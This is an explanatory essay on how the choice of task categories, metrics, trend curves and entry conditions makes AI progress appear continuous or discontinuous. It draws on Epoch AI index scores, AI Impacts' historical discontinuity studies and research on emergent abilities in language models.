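# How the choice of task categories makes AI progress look continuous or discontinuous

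## What counts as a jump in AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same test tasks and comparing the results. Progress looks continuous when each new system performs about as well as people would expect from the earlier ones, and discontinuous when one performs far better than that. People looking at the same systems often disagree about which they are seeing. Much of the disagreement comes from how they group the tasks, how they score them and which earlier results they compare with.

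Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model (LLM), in June 2026. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls it an inflection point, the first of a class of models that can solve a problem by brute force once someone gives them a clear goal and the right tools. But the model is almost exactly on trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many tests into one number. The best ECI score had been rising in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. On the day of the release, the trend line was at 161.95 and Fable 5 scored 162.48, which put it about two weeks ahead of the trend.

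That lead is too small to mean much, since the 90 percent interval around Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI also included Fable 5 among the 13 record-setting models it used to draw the line, which pulls the line slightly towards Fable 5's score. Still, nothing in the index looks like a break in June 2026. Willison was describing what one programmer could suddenly get done, which the index doesn't measure, so both descriptions could be right.

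### Tasks, metrics and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A metric is a quantity used to measure progress, such as the share of tasks passed. A task category is a set of tasks whose results people report together under one label, such as "coding". The frontier is the best result that any system has achieved by a given date.

The verdict on a single model can depend on the task category. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In cybersecurity, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model behind Fable 5, showed a "leap" in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities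 overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Participating companies reported far more flaws after the model arrived, but they were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding them.

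The size of a jump also depends on whose frontier is measured. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was 161.71, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and Fable 5 raised it by less than a point. Anthropic's previous best was Claude Opus 4.8, released only twelve days before Fable 5, at 157.73. Fable 5 improved on that by 4.75 points, or about four months of progress at the prevailing rate. Someone who worked mainly with Anthropic's models would therefore have seen a much bigger jump than the industry as a whole made. Todd raises the same possibility about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may simply have caught up.

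### Why mathematical continuity does not help

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if the change in its height can be made as small as you like by looking at a short enough stretch of time. AI models are released separately, so a graph of the best score stays flat until a model sets a new record, then rises vertically. By the strict definition, every advance is therefore a discontinuity, however small. But anyone can draw a smooth curve through a finite set of points, so it is just as easy to claim that progress is continuous.

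The height of the steps also depends on how often companies release models. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but after February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is a step of about two points. If companies had released one model a year, each step would have been 14 points at the same pace of progress. A discontinuity, or jump, is a new result far above what people had reason to expect, given the earlier trend and the time since the last step.

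### A jump in level and a change of pace

A jump in level raises the curve once, and progress may then continue at its old speed. A change of pace is a lasting change in the curve's slope, and it can happen without any single step that anyone would notice at the time.

Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the index's frontier rose by about 6 points a year. It has risen by 14 a year since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. At 136.6, o1-mini itself scored only about four points above the line for non-reasoning models. That is seven or eight months of progress at the old rate, and it was still inside Epoch AI's 90 percent band for the next model on the old line. Extended to June 2026, the old line reaches only about 144. Fable 5 scored nearly 19 points higher, which put it almost three years ahead at the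 old rate, though it was only two weeks ahead of the newer trend. Most of the gap from the old line had built up over a dozen releases.

Such a change is harder to date than to see. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, some months before the reasoning models came out, and the statistical tests for a break have their own problems.

A single result can be evidence of a jump in level, but it is very weak evidence of a change of pace. Todd notes that one data point barely changes the best guess about a trend. The possible causes of a jump also have different implications for pace. If Anthropic made an unusually large, one-off increase in the computing power it used for training, it brought future progress forward and can't keep making such increases, so the level jumps and the pace falls back. If models are learning general skills that carry over from one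 long task to another, the faster pace should last. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at perhaps twice their earlier rate, as Wu (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*. This finding is about pace, and it could be true even if no single model was a leap.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group, looked through the history of technology for jumps in order to judge how likely AI is to produce one. It needed a measure that would work equally well for ships and for explosives, and it settled on years of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure, whose core is four steps:

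1. Choose a metric and collect its past record values. For cotton gins, machines that take the seeds out of cotton, this might be the cotton cleaned per worker per day, or the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries.
2. Work out the earlier rate of progress, as the average between the last record and some earlier point that seems to belong to the same trend.
3. Divide the new gain by that rate, to express it in years.
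4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of the discontinuity $D$ is

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

where $y$ is the value of the metric, $t$ the date in years and $r$ the earlier rate per year. In the example that AI Impacts gives, the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

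Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero, however startling the jump is. The procedure also measures from the last record rather than from the trend line, which can matter for small differences. Fable 5 scored 0.77 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 20 days of progress at 14 points a year, but it came 47 days later. By this measure it was four weeks behind schedule, yet it was two weeks ahead of Epoch AI's trend line. The results differ because GPT-5.5 Pro was itself above the line.

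AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It adds the label "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. It uses this label because sparse or irregular data can easily produce large discontinuities. If nobody could have confidently predicted the next point, an unusual value is not very surprising.

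First steps from zero need separate treatment. When the first scooter of a new brand is made, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which would have taken forever at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) excludes these cases from its count because every new kind of thing has one. Claims that an AI model is the first to do something at all are often of this kind. Such a first may be important, but it can't be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate until someone finds a broader metric on which earlier systems scored above zero.

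### The curve one assumes

Step 2 involves an implicit choice about the shape of the earlier trend. Suppose the metric in the 600-unit example had climbed from 400 to 600 over the previous hundred years. A straight line through those two points rises by 2 units a year, but an exponential curve fits them equally well, and so does a hyperbola, which approaches infinity at a finite date. The three trends would have taken different numbers of years to reach 800.

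| Shape of the earlier trend | Years from 600 to 800 | Discontinuity after subtracting 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 95 |
| Exponential | 71 | 66 |
| Hyperbola | 50 | 45 |

With real data the spread can be much wider. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's giant steamship of the 1850s. It has no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had been close to the overall record a few years before. On the usual assumption that past growth was linear or exponential, the ship was around 400 years ahead of the trend in both tonnage and displacement. If past growth is fitted with a hyperbola instead, it was 11 or 13 years ahead. Between 1637 and 1876, the warships themselves show eleven moderate discontinuities in tonnage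 and six in displacement on the usual assumption, and none on the hyperbola.

A jump that disappears when measured against a hyperbola may still be real. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, and no result can be further ahead of the curve than the time left until then, so results close to that date are almost guaranteed to look only slightly ahead. Another worry is that someone who can pick any curve after seeing the data can make any jump disappear. AI Impacts guards against this by treating trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and it doesn't look for curves that fit better. It accepts a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two surprises in a row. These rules are sensible, but they determine how readily a result counts as a surprise, and another researcher could reasonably set them differently.

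A related objection concerns the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a gain a "big leap" requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection seems right about gains measured in points. It applies less to gains measured in years, because stretching or squeezing the scale shifts the trend line and the new result together, so the date at which the line would have reached that result stays the same. Gains in years still depend on an assumption about how the line continues, which is the *Great Eastern* problem again.

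Capability can also be plotted against variables other than time. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi judges that Mythos was not a trend break after accounting for the time elapsed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, but that this ability was itself effectively a trend break. A plot of capability against model size may therefore look smooth even where a plot against time shows a bend.

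### How common jumps have been

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Most failed the robustness test. The 14 that were both large and robust occurred in 12 of the trends and came from just ten events, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons.

Discontinuities were much more common in some kinds of metric than in others. The sixteen trends that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, while the six that tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, had two. The sample is small and uneven, but it gives some reason to ask whether any reported jump in AI is in a metric that people were actually trying to improve.

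AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offers its totals only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends have them, not as a base rate. The two AI trends in the collection are the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, which is a very short trend. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, but the chess record contains an advance in 2007 worth a bit over five years, which AI Impacts elsewhere uses to illustrate what a discontinuity is.

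The ten-year cut-off is nearly useless for present-day AI. Ten years at the current rate would be 140 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the 108 points between the weakest model in its data and Fable 5. Disputes about recent models are over leads of a few months, so even small measurement errors matter. Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is an example. The site Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, gives it a score of 174. The line that Epoch AI drew in September reaches about 168 in mid-November, so the model looks some five months early and sits near the top edge of the 90 percent band. But Epoch AI recalculates all the scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks. Lee has Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, have it at 166, and a shift of that size would account for about a third of Fable 5.2's lead. After some weeks of heavy use, Willison could not decide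 whether Fable 5.2 was a new inflection point or one more incremental improvement.

Anyone judging a claim of this kind has to make several choices, or find out how somebody else made them:

1. whether to average over many tasks or follow each one separately;
2. where the boundary of the task category runs, and what a system must be able to do before its results count;
3. whether to score tasks as passed or failed, or to give credit for partial success;
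4. what mix of short and long tasks to include;
5. how to combine benchmarks into an index, which earlier trend to compare it with, and how much evidence to require before accepting a change of pace;
6. how to word the task, if the claim is a forecast that someone will later have to settle.

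## How averaging over many tasks hides jumps in single tasks

Labels such as "language", "coding", "agentic" and "research" make AI results easier to report, but they overlap. In agentic work, a model takes many steps on its own, using tools. Fixing a bug in a software project is agentic because the model has to find the faulty file, change it and run the tests. It is also coding, so someone has to decide which category the result counts toward.

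*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a common method of grouping benchmarks. It assigns each one to one of five "capability dimensions" based on the main ability it targets, then averages the scores within each dimension. "Programming ability" contains ten benchmarks and "comprehensive reasoning" only two, so a 20-point gain on a single benchmark raises the programming average by 2 points but the reasoning average by 10.

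### One release under five groupings

Suppose a company releases a new model, and its scores out of 100 compare with the old model's as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Summarising | 85 | 88 | 3 |
| Writing a function | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| Fixing a repository bug | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| Running a data analysis | 15 | 60 | 45 |
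| Choosing a research question | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The next table groups these results in five ways. Its last column uses AI Impacts' measure and assumes, for simplicity, that every average had been rising by 10 points a year and that the old model was a year old.

| Category | Tasks included | Average gain | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Translation, summarising | 2.5 | 9 months behind |
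| Coding | Function, repository bug | 26.5 | 20 months ahead |
| Research | Data analysis, research question | 24 | 17 months ahead |
| Agentic | Repository bug, data analysis | 45 | 42 months ahead |
| All six | All of the above | 17.7 | 9 months ahead |

A reader who looked only at the "language" figure would think that progress had slowed, while one who looked only at "agentic" would see a leap, and both figures are calculated correctly. The "research" figure is the most misleading of the five because nearly all of its 24 points come from data analysis, and the model is still almost as bad at choosing a research question as before.

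The result also depends on how many tasks of each kind a category contains. If "coding" consisted of nine tasks like writing a function and one task of fixing a repository bug, its score would have risen by 11.7 points instead of 26.5.

### Ten tasks with separate or shared thresholds

An average smooths out jumps when they happen at different times. Suppose ten successive releases of a model are tested on ten tasks, and each release either always fails a task (scoring 0) or always completes it (scoring 100). In one case, each release adds success on one more task. In another, seven of the tasks need the same skill, such as recovering from a mistake halfway through a long job. The sixth release is the first to have that skill, so it is the first to complete those seven tasks. The other three are first completed at releases 2, 4 and 9.

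| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, staggered | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Average, shared | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Every task in both versions jumps straight from 0 to 100. Someone who saw only the staggered average would still call progress perfectly steady, although no task in it ever improved gradually. The change in an average of $N$ tasks is

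$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta s_i$$

where $\Delta s_i$ is the change in task $i$. One flip is therefore worth $100/N$ points, which is 10 points with ten tasks but only half a point with 200.

The flips don't need to be so evenly spaced for the average to look smooth. If each of ten tasks flips at a random release, independently of the others, the average gains 10 points per release with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the curve is very bumpy. With 200 such tasks, the standard deviation is only 2.1 points. But if the 200 tasks depend on just ten skills, with twenty tasks per skill, the standard deviation is 9.5 again. The smoothness depends on how many separate skills models have to learn, which may be few even when the list of tasks is long.

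### Single tasks and averages in early language models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes both smooth overall improvement and sudden jumps on single tasks. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. On three-digit addition, however, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day. Addition contributes so little to the loss that a model's accuracy on it can change very quickly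 without visibly affecting the loss.

These jumps appear as model size increases, not over time, and there are large gaps between the model sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so performance could have risen gradually between those sizes without anyone seeing it.

An average over many tasks can also appear to jump, as it did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the largest scored 60 percent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues split the exam into four groups of subjects and found curves of similar shape in all of them. We would expect this if the smaller models lacked a skill needed in every subject, perhaps the ability to handle the multiple-choice format. But Gopher's two largest versions had 7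 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 40-fold difference, so it is hard to say how sudden the change was.

The largest collection of single-task curves from that period comes from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks from 450 authors. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in 2022 the best models averaged below 20 on a scale where human experts would come close to 100. The average improved with model size, but individual tasks followed different patterns. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, tasks that relied on knowledge or memory improved gradually, while tasks with several steps or brittle metrics, such as strict pass-or-fail scoring, tended to improve abruptly at a particular model size.

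In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), average accuracy on 74 of the tasks closely followed perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. But on six tasks that the study had classed as sudden, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, while on twelve classed as gradual it rose steadily.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that scores stay near chance up to some model size and are well above chance beyond it. Their published lists contain 58 tasks that improved smoothly, 67 emergent ones, 45 that stayed at chance for every model, and 40 that fit none of these patterns. Of the emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, and 42 only with Google's later PaLM models. Even if each of those 42 had suddenly gained 30 points,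 together they would have added only 6 points to an average over all 210 tasks.

Narrower labels would not have separated the sudden tasks from the gradual ones. BIG-bench tasks carry keywords, often several each, and Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which keywords went with emergence. They listed simple arithmetic among the tasks that improved smoothly and multistep arithmetic among those that stayed flat. Modified arithmetic emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and elementary maths questions emerged with PaLM. In programming, automatic debugging emerged with PaLM, while a set of Python challenges stayed flat. A single "arithmetic" or "coding" score would have combined tasks with these different patterns.

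A jump in a single task can still be predictable. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on BIG-bench results to predict other results left out of its training data. It explained 94 percent of the variance on emergent tasks and 95 percent on the rest. It did well even on modified arithmetic, probably because its training data included the same jump in other models, or in the same model with a different number of worked examples in the prompt. This overlap makes the test fairly easy. When Ye and colleagues held back whole model families and whole tasks at once, the variance explained across all tasks fell to 86 percent.

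### Why a sum of small jumps looks smooth

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that fits both the smooth loss and the sudden abilities. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a basic skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Suppose that the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a share of examples

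$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and that each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. After a model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the loss still to be removed is the sum over all the quanta it hasn't learned:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, even though every term in the sum disappears in a single step. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then $n$ is proportional to the model's size, and the loss falls as a power of that size. Real loss curves have roughly this shape.

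Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or an even number of ones. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the hundredth most common about one example in 1,800. Their networks learned the subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. Someone who needed only the hundredth subtask would have seen the network go from total failure to success while the average loss barely changed.

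The results are less clear-cut on real language. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual words and word fragments in Pythia, a family of openly available models. On some of them the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta, but that also makes it rather hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues admit that their riskiest assumption is that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since they did not have several training runs at each size to compare.

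*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the model to work out how size and the supply of fresh text together limit what a language model can learn. The model implies that performance on a task category improves gradually if language models learn the skills it needs at widely different stages, and suddenly if it needs only one skill or several learned at about the same stage.

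Even a single task can average over several skills and hide jumps in each. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how the loss on each changed during training. This separated the digit positions but didn't reveal the skill of carrying a digit, because the loss on a single sum mixes several skills. They then split each example's loss according to the directions in which the model's parameters were moving, which revealed carrying as a separate skill. The total loss hides such breakthroughs better when they are spread more widely over time.

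### How closely scores on different benchmarks move together

How much averaging over a real category smooths out jumps depends on how much its tasks have in common. Several recent studies have measured how scores on different benchmarks vary together across models. They use factor analysis or principal component analysis, which summarize many separate scores with a few combined ones. If the first combined score captures most of the variance, it describes the models fairly well on its own.

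The first score captures much of the variance in benchmark results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds that it accounts for 79 percent across twelve benchmarks, using 96 configurations of recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, with signs of up to two further factors, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half. The studies differ too much in data and methods for a close comparison, but none finds a set of unrelated abilities.

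Benchmarks in the same category rank models only somewhat more similarly than benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks by hand into Math, Coding, Reasoning and Other, and found that the median correlation between model rankings was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories.

High correlations between tasks do not show that abilities arrive together. In the staggered version of the ten-task example, no two tasks flip at the same release. Yet the tasks that flip at releases 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.82 across the ten releases, and even those that flip at releases 4 and 8 have one of 0.43. Later models are better at nearly everything, and that alone is enough to produce high correlations.

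Zhu tried to remove this effect. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share, and 59.6 percent after an adjustment for release date. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Release date also reflects real differences between models, since newer ones are better. But the adjusted figure is more relevant to a buyer choosing between models of the same age.

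Zhu also tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and include agentic coding and tool use, should be a separate category. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule set before the analysis. Yet when Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81 percent of the variance, compared with 77 percent for a simple average. The gain was similar for the other benchmarks, and it reversed with tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. A single index therefore seems to lose a little information about most benchmarks, but the results don't make a strong case for separating the economic ones in particular.

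Other results give more reason to keep categories separate. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most of 56 subjects follow general ability closely, while a smaller group departs substantially. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks, such as MMLU, and agentic ones, such as fixing repository bugs. The range of models may explain part of the apparent conflict with the other studies. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when benchmarks span many years of models, and models of similar age have much less shared improvement to produce them.

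The structure may also change as developers change their methods. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that on four benchmarks the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, so it is only suggestive.

None of this settles why scores rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives all the benchmarks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Its analysis found a second, weaker component associated with strong agentic scores and poor results in vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models typically had this profile at the time, which is mild evidence for the contingent explanation because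 Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. If the deep explanation is right, a single advance could lift almost every category at once. Under the contingent explanation, the broad average should stay fairly smooth as long as developers keep improving many abilities at different times, though a sudden concentration of effort could move one category well ahead of the rest.

### Choosing a category for a decision

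A broad average covers more of what people use AI for than a single task does, and it is much less noisy. The BIG-bench task on logical arguments has only 32 questions. If two models each get half of them right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for each score and about 12.5 for the difference, so a 12-point gain could easily be luck. Averaging over twenty tasks of that size reduces the standard error of the difference to below 3 points, provided the errors are independent. Single-task results are also easy to cherry-pick. Among 200 tasks on which nothing had really changed, four or five would show a gain of more than two standard errors by chance, and people would naturally talk about those.

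But one new skill can matter more than everything else in the average. Ganguli and colleagues worry that harmful abilities may appear abruptly in large models, and a model that has just acquired one could look ordinary on a 200-task average. Averages can hide useful skills too. In the invented example, a firm that pays people to fix software bugs might have good reason to reorganise its work, even if its managers had seen only the modest gain in "language".

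It therefore makes sense to choose tasks by asking which ones would change the decision at hand. Someone deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards should track the specific dangerous skill, with enough questions to keep the noise down. A broad set of tasks is better for measuring the general pace of progress, as long as somebody fixes the list before the results come in. Someone who wants AI to carry out whole research projects has to watch the weakest necessary step. Even a skilled analysis of a bad question has little value, and in the invented example the new model chooses a good research question only 8 percent of the time, although it averages 34 on "research".

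When only a broad average has been published, the median gain is also worth asking for. In the invented example, the average gain was 17.7 points but the median was only 5.5, because two of the six tasks account for 90 of the 106 points gained.

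## How the boundary of a category can create a jump

An entry condition is a requirement that a system must meet before its results count in a category. A technology can improve steadily for years before it meets this requirement, and when it does, all of that improvement enters the record at once. Older technologies are better examples of this than AI because their records are longer.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

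Passenger liners made the fastest known Atlantic crossings between 1841 and 1909, and record speeds rose in small steps to about 26 knots. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that the flight was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew just hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles.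 By the time planes could fly that far, they were much faster than ships. The general airspeed record, which doesn't require an ocean crossing, has no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress until 1956.

If $v_i(t)$ and $d_i(t)$ are the speed and range of the $i$-th type of craft at time $t$, the best speed for crossing a distance $R$ is

$$B(t) = \max_{i:\; d_i(t)\, \ge\, R} v_i(t)$$

Even if speed and range both rise smoothly, $B$ will jump on the day that a faster type of craft reaches the range $R$. The height of the jump is the difference between that craft's speed and the old record. If the record had been for crossing a narrower sea, planes would have qualified earlier, when they were slower, so the jump would have been smaller.

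### Fast trends that overtake slow ones

A record's trend can also change when the category has no entry condition. The altitude record for man-made objects covers balloons, shells and rockets alike. If rockets start far below the record but improve faster than everything else, the record follows the slower technology until rockets pass it, and someone watching only the record would not expect the change. Grace suspects that something like this happened. In 1957, pellets shot into space were 35 years ahead of the altitude trend, but they would have been less surprising compared with the trend for liquid-fuelled rockets alone.

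Strictly speaking, overtaking produces a bend rather than a jump, because the two curves are at the same height where they cross. But records come at intervals. Suppose the new trend rises $k$ times as fast as the old one, and the last record fell exactly at the crossing. A record set $\Delta t$ years later contains $k\,\Delta t$ years of progress at the old rate, so after subtracting the time that passed, the discontinuity is

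$$D = (k-1)\,\Delta t$$

If $k$ is 10, a two-year wait produces an 18-year discontinuity, and a one-month wait produces a nine-month discontinuity.

When records are set often, a sharp change in the rate of progress may not register as a discontinuity. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour per year to rising 164. But the records came so close together that AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single straight trend. When it divided the series into several shorter trends, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

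Grace counts sharp changes of pace in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

Reasoning models may have overtaken other language models in the same way. The frontier of Epoch AI's index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, so $k$ is about 2.3. With seven weeks between records, the first record after the crossing would have been only about nine weeks early. This helps explain why no single release looked like a break.

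### Foreseeing the intercontinental missile

Until the late 1950s, aircraft were the fastest way to get a bomb across the Atlantic, and the last big advance in AI Impacts' data was a plane that flew at 288 knots in 1945. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at around 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the trend.

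A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start fast in order to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ travels a distance $R = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is

$$v_h = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, 24 times the speed of the 1945 plane. A missile less than a hundred years ahead of the trend would have been too slow to travel more than 300 kilometres.

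Rockets were already very fast by then. In 1944 a German V-2 reached a height of 175 kilometres. By the same simplified physics, a projectile can travel twice as far as it can climb, which suggests a range of about 350 kilometres and a horizontal speed of roughly 2,500 knots. That is nearly nine times as fast as the plane of 1945. Someone tracking rockets' speed and range could have predicted that the transatlantic record would jump once rockets could cross the ocean, and roughly by how much. The date would have been harder to predict because it depended on how quickly their range grew.

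The R-7 did not affect the record for the fastest passenger crossing of the Atlantic because it could not carry passengers. The next discontinuity in that record after 1945 was Concorde's in 1973, equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate.

### One invention measured in two ways

In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable made short messages far faster to send but did not speed up long ones. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate, a 1,400-word message would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a fast ship, and a 5,000-word message would have taken 34 days. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length it calls somewhat arbitrary, and finds a discontinuity of 2,085 years.

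This metric has an entry condition too. Telegraphs had worked on land since the 1840s, but they didn't count until a cable crossed the ocean. A broader measure is a link's data rate multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in that measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they are unlikely to change the conclusion.

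Whether nuclear weapons look like a jump depends on whether the metric is power per kilogram or power per dollar. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development included. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in power per dollar.

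Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress is generally smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. Grace's possible counterexample is explosive power delivered per dollar, which is closer to what an air force wants than explosive power per dollar spent on bombs alone. It may have jumped because one plane can deliver a nuclear weapon, while the same power in ordinary bombs needs a whole fleet, and the planes and crews cost far more than the bombs.

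### Which kinds of metric jumped most

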